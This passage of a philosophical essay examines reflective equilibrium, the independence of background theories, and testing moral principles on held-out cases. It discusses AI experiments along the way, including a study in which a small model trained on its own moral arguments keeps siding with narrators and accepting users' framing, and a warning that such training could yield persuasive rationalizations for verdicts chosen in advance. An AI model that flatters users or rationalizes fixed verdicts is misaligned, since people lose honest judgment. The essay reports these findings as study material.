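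Another experiment shows how optimizing for coherence can spread an irrelevant style from some answers to others. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job, over 2,048 rounds. The emotional answers hardly changed, but the scientific ones gradually took on their style. By the end, the model was describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the clearest of three such experiments. Still, the answers did become more alike, without any scientific reason for the change.

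### Rewarding a model for its own moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested whether a model that learns to argue better also judges better. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that someone in each dilemma could fulfil either of two duties but not both. They then told Gemma 4 4B, a small model, to resolve each dilemma from a given standpoint, such as Kant's ethics or utilitarianism.

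The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared every pair in both orders for the quality of the argument. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made the model more likely to write answers like the winners. This training applied only to the visible answers, not to the private reasoning before them. The model's judgments were reasonably accurate. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it gave a consistent preference about two-thirds of the time, and 78.5% of those preferences agreed with human ratings.

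De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used existing tests to see whether moral judgment had improved. One comes from *ELEPHANT* (2025), which measures how far models go to protect a user's self-image. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, models approved of the poster's behaviour in 42% of cases where most readers had blamed the poster. A later addition, also used in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), pairs a post with a retelling by the other party to test whether a model sides with whoever is speaking.

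The table shows the results before and after training. It also shows the results of replacing the training with four examples in the prompt, either picked at random or chosen to discourage these faults.

| | Before training | After training | Four random examples | Four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator both times | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
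| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

Training halved the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options, but the model still sided with the narrator about as often as before. It also accepted users' premises slightly more and understood fables slightly less well. Four random examples made its verdicts even less sensitive to order while making it accept almost any framing, so this kind of consistency is very easy to produce. The improvement from training was also confined to the task. When the trained model judged human arguments, its preferences changed with their order more often than before (38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%).

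The training mainly changed the model's tone. Its answers used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, and they contained much less hedging. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach one from whatever premises are most readily available, usually the user's. They warn that the same training could produce persuasive rationalizations for a verdict chosen in advance. This warning seems right, since the prompts had already told the model which moral theory to argue from.

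The researchers trained two other versions of the model to see whether either of two changes explained the result. In one version they also trained the private reasoning, and in the other they replaced the novels' dilemmas with computer-generated ones. Both versions kept nearly all of the improvement in consistency but sided with the narrator more often than the main version (by 3.7 and 4.6 percentage points). Training the private reasoning recovered some of the lost accuracy on fables but made the model accept users' framing even more often.

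These results come from one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The figures for framing are especially uncertain. The rate of accepting a framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5% when the model scored its own answers, but from 54.3% to 58.6% when a larger model scored the same answers, so the two models clearly used different standards for what counts as accepting a framing. A larger model might gain more from the training, because it would judge more consistently.

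This is not a failed replication of the work on mathematics, because the methods differed. Qiu and colleagues looked for a set of answers to many questions that was probable as a whole. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded the better of several arguments about a single dilemma, and never compared the model's verdicts on different dilemmas. Siding with both parties to a conflict is a kind of incoherence, and a method that considered the two posts together might well have caught it. But blaming either party would have restored coherence, and only the model's prior beliefs about such conflicts would have favoured the right one.

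### A well-matched prior in ethics

Pretraining text is a good guide to the correct answers in school mathematics, because most published sums are right and the wrong ones are wrong in different ways. Text about ethics records what people say about morality, and it is much less clear how closely that matches what is right.

Moral labels chosen for coherence mostly match people's judgments. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied internal coherence maximization to everyday moral claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice. The resulting labels agreed with crowdsourced judgments at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. On a second set of moral questions, one small model's agreement on common-sense cases rose from 67% to 96%. But the second set excludes cases on which its raters disagreed, and the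 first is meant as a record of opinion, not a standard of right and wrong. The model and the answer key both draw on popular opinion, so we would expect them to agree even where popular opinion is mistaken.

Alizadeh and colleagues' most interesting result comes from giving models statements that a particular group has a particular human right, for example that women have the right to equal pay. Pretrained models failed to affirm the right 12.0% of the time, but only 4.1% of the time with internal coherence maximization. Perhaps coherence with the general principle corrected prejudiced exceptions, as defenders of reflective equilibrium would hope. But the improvement could also come from the method's known tendency to drift towards giving every claim the same label, which could earn a perfect score on this test because the desired answer was always to affirm the right.

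Coherence can also entrench a majority view. Suppose 60% of a society's writers think a husband may both decide where the family lives and control his wife's wages, 30% reject both claims, 5% accept only the first, and 5% accept only the second. A model that matched these writers perfectly would accept each claim 65% of the time. But the most coherent pair of answers is to accept both, so optimizing for coherence would raise the acceptance rate for each claim to 100%. This would eliminate the muddled views, but also a minority view that was just as consistent and, we would now say, correct.

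Qiu and colleagues reply that the correct answers only have to fit together better as a set, as measured by the model, than a typical set of answers does, even if some of them aren't the most popular answers. If the same writers also had firm beliefs about consent and fairness, adding questions about those might shift the result towards the minority answer. They give the historical example of slavery, saying that its inconsistency with universal human rights exposed its defenders.

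But slavery's defenders had another way to remove the inconsistency. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, Chief Justice Roger Taney argued that the signers of the Declaration of Independence could not have meant to include enslaved Africans when they called all men equal, because their conduct would then have flagrantly contradicted their principles. Taney narrowed the principle to fit the practice, whereas abolitionists demanded an end to slavery. Both positions are coherent, and a model trained on American writing of the 1850s might have assigned Taney's a higher probability.

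Qiu and colleagues also suggest that the prior could be a model that developers have already trained to behave well. Optimizing for coherence could then usefully extend that model's values to cases the developers never considered, but it would extend the developers' mistakes in the same way.

Constructivists have more reason for hope, because pretraining text contains some of the reflection they care about, including arguments that changed people's minds and later admissions of error. A model could conceivably learn which views survive criticism, not just which are common. To find out whether it had, we would need to compare its answers with conclusions we already had good reason to trust, as an answer key lets us do in school mathematics.

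## Independent background theories as a check

An answer key for school mathematics can check a model's answers because nobody wrote the key to match them. Moral reasoners have no answer key, but they have beliefs about other subjects, such as what a person is, how societies hold together and why some acts disgust us. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium hope that these background theories can partly check moral verdicts, provided nobody chose the theories to match the verdicts.

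### What Daniels requires

Daniels (1996) argues in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, first published in 1979, that agreement between judgments and principles can't by itself justify either, because the judgments may reflect only a person's class, culture, self-interest or historical accident. He therefore adds background theories, which must show that a principle is more acceptable than its rivals on grounds partly independent of its fit with the judgments. Otherwise, as Knight quotes him, there is "no gain" over narrow equilibrium.

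Background theories may also rest on moral judgments, so Daniels states the requirement in terms of those judgments. One set of considered judgments constrains the background theories, and another constrains the principles. He requires "interesting, nontrivial portions" of the two sets to be disjoint, meaning that they share no members. Under Knight's stricter version, no judgment can belong to both sets.

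Knight gives an example of background theories that fail to provide independent support. Suppose I am convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and I adopt a principle of justice to that effect. I support it with two theories, that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together they support the principle. But if I believe the second theory only because I am convinced that nobody should be very badly off, I have just repeated my original conviction. If I had come to that theory through physics or neuroscience, it would have been new support.

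It is less clear what it means for a judgment to constrain a principle. Harvard University's *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a course handout, points out that in equilibrium the principles should yield all the considered judgments, so in one sense every judgment constrains them. On that reading, no background theory could rest on separate moral judgments. The handout also suggests another reading, that a judgment constrains a principle if someone once revised the principle because the two conflicted. This second reading suits the worry about fitted principles better, because it depends on which judgments the author actually used. But it also means readers can't tell from a finished view whether it meets the requirement.

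### Rawls's theories of persons and society

Daniels applies the requirement to Rawls's two principles of justice. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off and are attached to positions open to everyone on fair terms. Defending both principles only by matching them to judgments about particular injustices, such as religious persecution, would be narrow equilibrium.

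Rawls also argues that people would choose these principles in the original position, where they don't know their own class, talents or religion. This argument adds little support for them if he designed the original position to produce them, and he admits to adjusting it when its results seem wrong. So Daniels asks what other reasons we have to accept its design.

One reason comes from a theory of persons, on which people are free and equal and can form and revise their own aims. If so, it makes sense to keep the choosers from favouring their own class or religion. Another comes from a theory of morality's role in society. If principles of justice give people with different aims a public way to settle their claims, the choosers should reject any principle that works only when few people know about it. General social theory bears on whether people who grew up under the principles would come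 to support them. Daniels argues that the theories of persons and of morality's role do not just redescribe the judgments behind the two principles.

His case is strongest for the theories about society, because historians and psychologists can gather evidence about which rules people will keep to. The theory of persons is harder to separate from the judgments. Rawls starts from the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust, and someone who gave up that conviction would probably stop believing that people are equal in the relevant sense. According to the handout, Rawls probably would not have defended himself this way, since he wanted moral theory to be largely independent of questions such as what makes someone the same person over time.

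### Checking the exception for the pilot

The reasoner in the opening example decided that nobody may kill one person to save several, except by redirecting an existing danger. The only support for the exception was the verdict about the pilot.

A theory of agency could support the exception by explaining, on other grounds, why people who redirect a danger are less responsible for the harm than people who create one. The theory might start from judgments about property instead of killing. Suppose we think that a landowner who diverts a flood from five farms to one owes less compensation than a landowner who opens a dam, flooding one farm to irrigate five. A theory that explained this by distinguishing between redirecting and creating dangers would rest on moral judgments, but not on those about the surgeon, the sheriff and the pilot, so it would be independent enough for Daniels. A rival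 theory might undermine the exception by implying that whoever decides where a danger goes is fully responsible for what it does there. But if a theorist distinguishes redirecting from creating only because it explains why the pilot may steer, the theory adds no support for the exception.

An account of where an intuition came from instead changes how much we trust it. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered pushing a man off a footbridge than when they considered diverting a trolley. According to Knight, Peter Singer explains this by saying that we evolved to react to kinds of violence that were possible for our distant ancestors, which didn't include killing by diverting a trolley. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally how long a way of killing has been possible.

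Perhaps we condemn the surgeon because he kills with his hands and excuse the pilot because he only moves a control. If so, the exception picks out the wrong feature. To find out, we would need cases that separate physical contact from the creation of a danger, such as one person who redirects a danger with his bare hands and another who creates one by pressing a distant button. If our verdicts depended on physical contact, the exception would lose its support. An account of the intuition's origins could also strengthen the exception, for example by showing that people acquire the intuition from long experience of emergencies rather than from squeamishness.

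Psychology alone can't settle this, because Singer also needs the premise that physical contact makes no moral difference. That premise is a moral judgment, though it can be independent if he didn't adopt it to get rid of verdicts like these. In general, purely factual theories are the least likely to repeat our moral judgments, but they have no bearing on a moral principle until we add a moral premise.

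### Counting a judgment twice

D. W. Haslett objected in 1987 that moral principles gain no support from background theories that largely depend on those same principles. He thought Daniels could avoid this circle only artificially, by leaving some judgments out of the narrow equilibrium so that they would look like fresh support later. Knight replies in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that the independence requirement forbids this. A judgment that bears on the principles must be counted in the narrow equilibrium and can't be counted again in favour of a background theory, so a theory that rests only on such judgments has no support.

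Daniels's requirement prevents double-counting, but some judgments bear on both principles and background theories. The judgment that slavery is wrong is evidence about justice and also about what persons are. If a reasoner could use it only to support her principles, she would seem free to accept a theory of persons that conflicts with it. She can avoid this by keeping all her beliefs consistent with all her judgments, and applying the requirement only when she works out how much support a principle has.

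Michael DePaul thinks the requirement is unnecessary, because someone who deliberately invented background beliefs to suit her judgments wouldn't be following the method. But people also do this without noticing, as the students in Holyoak and Simon's experiments did.

Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* mentions that the requirement also serves to catch accidental generalisations. Every coin in my pocket may be silver even though no law makes it so, and scientists recognise such accidents partly because no other theory explains them. DePaul replies that we could catch accidental moral generalisations by considering enough cases. Knight, citing Margaret Holmgren, suggests using both checks. More cases alone would not have helped Kant's neighbours, who would have approved of the husband's authority in one marriage after another.

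A reasoner can also change her background theories, such as a theory of agency that conflicts with the exception for the pilot. The Harvard handout argues that she must consider the theories relevant to morality, then the theories relevant to those, and so on through nearly all of philosophy. This gives her more beliefs to adjust, but each change also has more consequences. Someone who defends a principle about poverty by denying that people are responsible for their choices must also rethink praise, punishment and regret. A background theory limits fitting only if changing it would force her to change other beliefs, and she can change a theory invented for one case without changing anything else.

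### Careful reasoners with unreasonable views

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that someone can follow the method perfectly and still reach unreasonable conclusions. Background theories may not change the mind of their imagined man who believes that morality requires killing at random. He can accept all the facts we do, because none of them contradicts his belief without a moral premise, and he can reject any theory of persons that does contradict it. Daniels's requirement would stop him from claiming extra support from a theory he had invented for the purpose, but he could still keep his belief.

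One remedy would be to exclude unjustified judgments from the start. Most defenders of the method reject this because it requires a test for which judgments are unjustified, and that test might conflict with the theories they accept after full reflection. Knight prefers to make the reflection more demanding. In his 2006 paper he asks people to examine the views of other societies, try to explain the differences, and seek out experiences that offset the biases of their upbringing. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women. Knight admits that some prejudices may survive "in a rationalized form", but thinks every other method in ethics has the same limitation.

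McPherson thinks the method also gives reasonable people too little guidance. He thinks a method in ethics should help settle disputes about how to do ethics, such as whether to trust verdicts about outlandish cases. Wide equilibrium requires people to consider all reasonable arguments, including arguments about method. Greene, for instance, has argued that theories based on duties are largely after-the-fact rationalizations of emotional reactions. McPherson thinks this argument fails but is reasonable enough to deserve consideration. Someone who follows the method must therefore consider it, but still has to work out whether it succeeds.

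Scanlon largely accepts the charge of emptiness but denies that it is a serious objection. On his view, the method rules out treating any class of judgments as justified, or as worthless, before reflection begins. Knight adds that critics who want more are looking for a way to choose between moral views without relying on judgment, which he thinks is impossible.

McPherson is right that none of this shows whether Greene's argument works. But Daniels's requirement does give one definite instruction, to find out what a theory rests on before counting it for or against a principle. In Knight's example about poverty, doing this was enough to show that two impressive theories had added nothing.

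### A formal model of the adjustments

In 2021 Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a formal model of reflective equilibrium that a computer can run. A debate consists of sentences, which a simulated reasoner can accept or reject, and the logical relations between them. The reasoner starts with some commitments, finds the theory that scores best with those commitments, then finds the commitments that score best with that theory. This repeats until neither changes. With the model's standard weights, the score is

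score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Each part has a maximum of 1. Account is higher when what the theory implies matches the current commitments more closely. The other two are

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences the theory settles)²

faithfulness = 1 − (number of initial commitments given up ÷ number of sentences in the debate)²

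Imagine a debate with ten sentences in which each theory settles all ten. The reasoner's initial verdicts all fit the strict rule against killing one person to save several, except for the verdict about the pilot. Three possible outcomes have these scores:

| Outcome | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, verdict about the pilot reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9990 |
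| Two principles, all verdicts kept | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.9945 |
| One principle with a built-in exception, all verdicts kept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the standard weights, the model ranks giving up the verdict above adding a second principle. Swapping the weights for systematicity and faithfulness would reverse this ranking. But the model ranks the patched principle highest of all, because it counts principles without measuring how complicated each one is. Whether it penalises a gerrymandered principle therefore depends on whether someone wrote the principle as one sentence or two.

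The model can reach different equilibria depending on where it starts, and because the program breaks ties at random, it can reach different ones even from the same starting point. In 2023 Andreas Freivogel simulated reasoners with different starting commitments and found that the process increased agreement among them, though they didn't all reach the same equilibrium.

This is some evidence against the fear that any starting point is as good as any other. It is weaker evidence that reflection leads to the truth, because the simulated reasoners consider the same sentences and share a strong preference for systematic theories, which would make them converge whether or not those theories were true. The 2021 model also doesn't represent background theories separately, so it can't show whether independent ones would reduce the number of equilibria.

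### When one model writes everything

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, the philosopher Matthew Brophy argues that developers who align language models already follow something like the wide method. On his account, the raw training text corresponds to people's initial judgments, and human ratings of a model's answers correspond to considered judgments. The principles are written rules or the tendencies that the model learns, and the background theories include ethical theory, law and psychology. Developers test the model, find faults and retrain it, much as a philosopher goes back and forth between cases and principles. Brophy mainly criticizes some developers for treating the model's written constitution as fixed, even when a case casts doubt on it.

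Independence is a bigger problem for the comparison. In his table of correspondences, Brophy treats draft constitutional principles as considered judgments, constitutional principles as moral principles, and constitutions as background theories. If one document fills all three roles, agreement among them gives no support to any of them. Brophy concedes that a constitution comes from the model's designers and is not an independently verified theory. He also says that the designers, not the model, do the real reflecting.

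Suppose a developer asks a single model for verdicts about killing, a principle that fits them, and a theory of agency that supports the principle. If the model writes all three in one conversation, its verdicts are part of the input when it writes the theory. The theory may then be another after-the-fact justification, and a reader couldn't tell this from the theory's quality.

Daniels's requirement concerns the grounds for a theory, not how many people hold it, so using a single model does not automatically violate it. The developer could have a fresh copy of the model write a theory of agency without seeing the verdicts, keep the first version, and only then check which exceptions it supports. The developer would also have a record of what each copy had seen, so it would be much easier than with a philosopher to find out which verdicts had led to which revisions.

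But both copies learned from the same text, which probably includes decades of writing about trolleys. The fresh copy may reproduce a theory of agency that a philosopher devised to fit those verdicts. Using another company's model would reduce this problem only slightly, since its training text would overlap heavily with theirs. A developer could also request a hundred theories and report only the one that helps.

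Sources outside the model can provide a better check. Brophy suggests asking a wide range of people how a model should behave in specific situations, and comparing the model's predictions of human ratings with new ratings from people who are trying to make it misbehave. Knight reports Alice Baderin's argument that the public's judgments about cases are useful because they are independent of philosophers' principles, which philosophers' own judgments can hardly be. The public's judgments are less independent of a language model, which learned from what the public wrote. New findings about the world are harder to adjust to fit a principle. If a model defends a rule that lets doctors lie to patients by claiming that patients will trust them anyway, researchers can find out whether patients do.

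Brophy also proposes that tools for examining a model's internal workings could act as background theories with a veto. These could do for a model what Singer's evolutionary story tries to do for people. Researchers can also test the results by experiment, as Cox and colleagues did when they reversed models' verdicts by altering their internal activity. Suppose a model's exception for redirected dangers turned out to depend on whether the word "trolley" appeared in the question. Its developer would have a good reason to distrust the exception, and would need only one moral premise, that the word makes no moral difference.

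## Testing principles on held-out cases

The reasoner who made an exception for the pilot could also test the exception on cases that didn't suggest it. Philosophers of science call success on such a test prediction, and they contrast it with accommodation, which is fitting a theory to known facts. Most of them now care whether the theorist used a fact, not when it was discovered. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, but Einstein is often credited with predicting it because he apparently didn't build the theory to fit it. An old verdict can test a moral principle in the same way if the principle's author didn't use the verdict to form the principle.

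### Why a prediction can count for more

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person predicts the same hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 predictions turn out to be right. We would trust the second person far more about the last toss, although the two lists are identical. The first person could list the 99 results just by watching, but the second probably has a reliable way to predict tosses, because hardly anyone could get 99 right by luck.

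Marc Lange changes the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. We then trust both people about equally, because anyone can see the pattern. So prediction seems to matter most when we can't tell by looking at a theory whether its parts belong together, and we often can't tell this about a principle with several exceptions.

Peter Lipton offers a different explanation. He thinks theorists who have to accommodate an awkward fact are prone to fudge their theories, and may not notice how unnatural the theories become. For example, when chemists found that some substances get heavier as they burn, defenders of phlogiston, which burning things supposedly release, proposed that it had negative weight. Theorists can't fudge a theory in this way when they are predicting a result they don't know yet.

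Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the difference to the danger of overfitting, which means fitting a theory to errors in the data. In their example, a scientist named Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while another, Annie, builds hers from all of it. If that is all we know, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. But if they propose the same theory, or if we can calculate Akaike's score for each theory, it no longer matters who predicted what. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it includes no safeguard against overfitting. Philosophers don't agree on how to count a moral principle's parameters, so we can rarely calculate such a score in ethics, and a record of correct predictions should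 count for more there.

### When fitting known facts is legitimate

Facts can support a theory that someone built to fit them. Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, used an urn of black and white tickets to refute some philosophers' claim that they never do. Suppose we draw a ticket a thousand times, putting it back each time, and 600 of the draws are black. We conclude that about 60% of the tickets are black. We chose that figure to fit the draws, and the draws support it very well.

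The inference works because we already know how the draws produce the data, and only the proportion is unknown. More generally, John Worrall argues that facts used to fill in a missing number in a theory support the completed theory only if we have independent reason to accept the rest of it. Suppose a philosopher holds that we may break one person's arm to save enough other people from the same injury, and she uses people's verdicts to work out that "enough" means five. The verdicts support a threshold of five over one of fifty, but they give much less support to the idea that there is a threshold at all, because she assumed there was one before she looked at them.

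Howson also agrees with John Maynard Keynes about why predictions seem superior. Someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it, while a theory devised to fit the data may have none. On this view, the exception for the pilot is weak because nothing else supports it, not because it came after the verdict. That seems right for readers who can judge how plausible a principle is apart from the verdicts. It is less helpful to someone reading a fluent defence by a system that could have defended the opposite principle just as fluently. She may not trust her own sense of what is plausible, but she can still check a prediction.

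Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that accommodation, or building a theory to fit known data, has one advantage over prediction. Scientists who already have a theory may be tempted to manipulate or invent data that confirm it, and we have less reason to suspect this if they designed the theory to fit the data. Moral verdicts are easier to distort than most data, and a philosopher who knows what her principle implies can distort them without being dishonest. She could get the advantages of both accommodation and prediction by collecting all the verdicts first, having someone withhold a random half, and building her principle from the other half. She could then test whether the principle predicts the withheld verdicts, which nobody could have distorted to fit it.

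### A protocol

A reasonable test of a moral principle would go like this:

1. Freeze the principle. Write it down with instructions for applying it, and change neither afterwards.
2. State a rule that generates new cases, and pick cases from it at random.
3. Ask people who have not seen the principle for their verdicts.
4. Have other people, who have not seen those verdicts, apply the principle to each case. Have them do the same with a simpler rival.
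5. Compare how often each one matches the verdicts.
6. Do not use the cases again to test a revised principle.

For the pilot, the rule might combine a danger (a flood, a runaway lorry or a cloud of gas) with the number of people at risk and whether the agent redirects the danger or creates a new one. The simpler rival is the strict rule that nobody may kill one person to save several. The two principles agree whenever the agent creates a danger, so only the redirection cases can distinguish them. Suppose there are ten of those and the verdicts support the exception in eight. That is suggestive, but if each verdict were a coin toss, eight or more would support the exception 5.5% of the time. The instructions must also define "existing danger" in advance. Otherwise the author could wait for the verdicts before deciding whether a trolley that someone speeds up is still the same danger, which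 is the freedom Norcross complained about in Kamm's account.

If "permissible" and "wrong" are equally likely, a principle with no connection to the verdicts would match all ten new cases by luck once in 1,024 tries. But if people condemn 80% of the new cases, the rule that everything is wrong has an 11% chance of a perfect score, which is another reason to compare the principle with a simple rival.

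A perfect score by luck also becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. If a system tests 1,000 worthless principles on ten cases, there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets every case right. In the example with 32 kinds of case, 1,048,576 principles fitted the first twelve verdicts. Exactly 1,024 of those will also fit the verdicts on ten more kinds of case, whatever those verdicts are. Cohen and Jensen's *Overfitting Explained* traces overfitting to picking the best of many candidates and then judging its score as if it had been the only one, when it should be compared with the best score that chance would produce among that many. One remedy is a longer test. With twenty cases instead of ten, the chance that any of the 1,000 worthless principles gets a perfect score falls to about 0.1%.

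Deborah Mayo describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, some high correlations were likely to appear by chance, so finding them was a poor test of any link. A philosopher who keeps revising a principle and trying it on the same cases is doing something similar. After the first revision, those cases have helped to build the principle, so fitting them is a poor test of it.

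### Powers's doubts

Powers is not sure that held-out samples suit ethics. It is unclear how to choose which cases to hold back, and we may not have enough good data to spare any. Failed moral predictions are also hard to spot. If a model predicts clouds and the sky is clear, we know it did badly, but we have no comparable way to check a model of when to turn the trolley.

Powers instead proposes to revise models mainly for cases that a simple rule can generate, provided those cases all call for the same kind of evaluation. The idea was inspired by teaching undergraduates, who, given five minutes, almost always invent good new counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has a recipe for such counterexamples, which starts with a well-founded belief, adds some bad luck that would normally make it false, and then adds some good luck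 that makes it true after all.

Powers offers this as an alternative to holding cases back, but it also answers two of the doubts. A recipe for moral cases could produce hundreds of them, and a random draw can decide which to hold back. Getting careful verdicts is harder, since people may get bored and answer carelessly by the hundredth variation on a flood, but many people can share the work. However, the recipe would probably have left out Kamm's second tractor case, which exposed a real fault in her principle. It seems better to score a principle on generated cases and also keep looking for strange ones that might break it.

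Testing on held-out cases may still not show whether a principle has failed. The protocol treats a disagreement between a principle and a new verdict as evidence against the principle, but the verdict may be wrong instead.

### Statistical learning theory

Harman and Kulkarni's *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009) summarises their 2007 book on statistical learning theory, which studies how well rules learned from examples classify new cases. The book is about inductive reasoning in general. Harman and Kulkarni accept that people adjust their methods and beliefs to each other until they reach reflective equilibrium, but say there is considerable evidence that the results are "fragile and unreliable". They would rather justify a method by how likely it is to lead to correct conclusions.

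According to a central result in the theory, picking the rule that best fits the data works for some classes of rules and not others. A class of rules "shatters" a set of cases if, for every possible assignment of verdicts to those cases, some rule in the class fits. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

Suppose the only feature present in one case is that the agent intends the death, in a second that the victim consented, and in a third that the agent created the danger. Whatever verdicts we reach on these three cases, one of the 12 principles that use at most one of the five features will fit them. These principles can't fit every combination of verdicts on any four cases, because there are 16 combinations and only 12 principles. The VC dimension of this class of 12 is therefore 3. The class of all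 4.3 billion principles can fit any verdicts on all 32 kinds of case, so its VC dimension is 32.

If a class of rules has a finite VC dimension, we can calculate how many cases we need before the best-fitting rule will very probably be almost as accurate on new cases as the best rule in the class. If the dimension is infinite, no number of cases guarantees this. A philosopher who may add any exception, about any feature she can think of, therefore has no such guarantee. If she restricts the class, even its best rule may be a poor one. Harman and Kulkarni describe methods that balance fit against complexity instead. With enough cases, these methods get as close as we like to the best possible accuracy, but nobody can say in advance how many cases that will take.

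Some methods with the same long-run property classify a new case by its resemblance to old ones, without stating any principle. Harman and Kulkarni also suggest that a related method, which uses information about what cases have come up, might explain one kind of moral particularism. So particularists could take the test too, by comparing each new case with ones they have already judged. If a principle predicts no better than they do, it may still help us understand the verdicts, but predictive success gives us no reason to prefer it.

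In their review of *Reliable Reasoning*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson object that the book's theory explains how to predict accurately, which is different from finding true rules. When data are scarce, a simple false rule often predicts better than a complicated true one. Predictions can also fail when someone changes how the cases arise. Nicotine-stained clothes are a good sign that someone will get lung cancer, but if a government policy got everyone's clothes washed, the stains would disappear and the cancers would not. Similarly, a principle that condemned only physical contact might predict most everyday verdicts, because people who kill with their bare hands have usually also created the danger. Test cases should therefore vary features such as physical contact and creating the danger independently.

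### Predicting choices in unseen dilemmas

Psychologists have used the Moral Machine's large dataset of decisions about self-driving cars to model moral choice. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) note that experiments often identify principles that influence people's judgments but don't show what people will do when those principles conflict. They used machine learning to help build a model that predicts these choices and is still simple enough to interpret.

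*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) develops the procedure. Individual choices are noisy, so the researchers compared their simple model with the predictions of a flexible machine-learning model trained on the same data. Where the two differed most, the simple model was probably missing something real. This is a sensible way to decide which exceptions to add, because it ignores errors that nobody could have predicted. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) addresses the shortage of data about any one person by also using the choices of others in the same group to infer how much weight that person gives to different moral considerations.

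Inverse constitutional AI, which compresses a record of choices into written principles, is closer to what philosophers do. In one experiment, *Inverse Constitutional AI* used pairs of chatbot answers that four people had compared. In each of six runs, the program built its principles from 65 pairs, and a model then applied them to 65 unseen pairs. The program discarded principles that were relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, a crude safeguard against narrow exceptions.

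With the original labels, the models agreed with people about as often when they simply picked the better answer as when they followed the principles. The researchers expected this because the models' training had already given them similar preferences, but it means even a high score on unseen cases may not be evidence for the principles. So the researchers also reversed all the labels, marking the worse answer as the better one. GPT-4o then agreed with 66% of the unseen labels when it followed the principles and 27% when it didn't. In a larger version, with 324 pairs for building the principles and 324 for testing them, the figures were 61% and 34%.

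So the principles did carry information that the model wasn't already using, but they predicted the labels less accurately than a short instruction to reverse every choice would have. If GPT-4o had ignored the principles and reversed its usual choice every time, it would have agreed with 73% of the labels in the smaller test and 66% in the larger one. The researchers did test a reversed annotator, and they point out that it does well on some datasets but can't adapt to others. That is a fair defence of the program, which had to find the reversal itself, but it doesn't make the program's principles any more accurate on these labels.

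In the newest results, Clifford and colleagues tested lists of principles on unseen choices from three collections, using six models. One collection covers conversations about social and ethical matters. They also tried to improve the principles with a program that dropped weak ones early, then gave a model examples of where a middling principle had succeeded and failed and had it rewrite the principle to be more general and less ambiguous. Philosophers respond to counterexamples in a similar way, but the program did not use the test cases in its revisions. The table shows how often the lists matched people's choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

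| | A model applies the list | Each principle gets one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Original principles | 64.5% | 60.7% |
| Filtered and rewritten principles | 65.5% | 64.6% |

The new principles applied to more cases and were individually right more often, but the model that applied the whole list improved by only one percentage point, less than the margin of error on either figure. The gain was larger under simple voting, perhaps because clearer principles leave less for a model to fill in. Clifford and colleagues also found that lists with substantially different content could predict choices equally well, so predicting unseen cases well didn't show which list was the correct account of people's reasons. Most of these choices were about which answer people preferred, so they are little evidence of how accurately a written list of principles would predict moral verdicts.

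### Errors that old and new verdicts share

A held-out test can expose a principle fitted to random errors, because the same errors are unlikely to recur in the new verdicts, but not one fitted to a bias that the new verdicts share. Suppose nine people judge each new case and we go by the majority. If each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. But if a shared bias gives each a 70% chance of being wrong about a certain kind of case, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time, and adding more judges makes a wrong majority even more likely.

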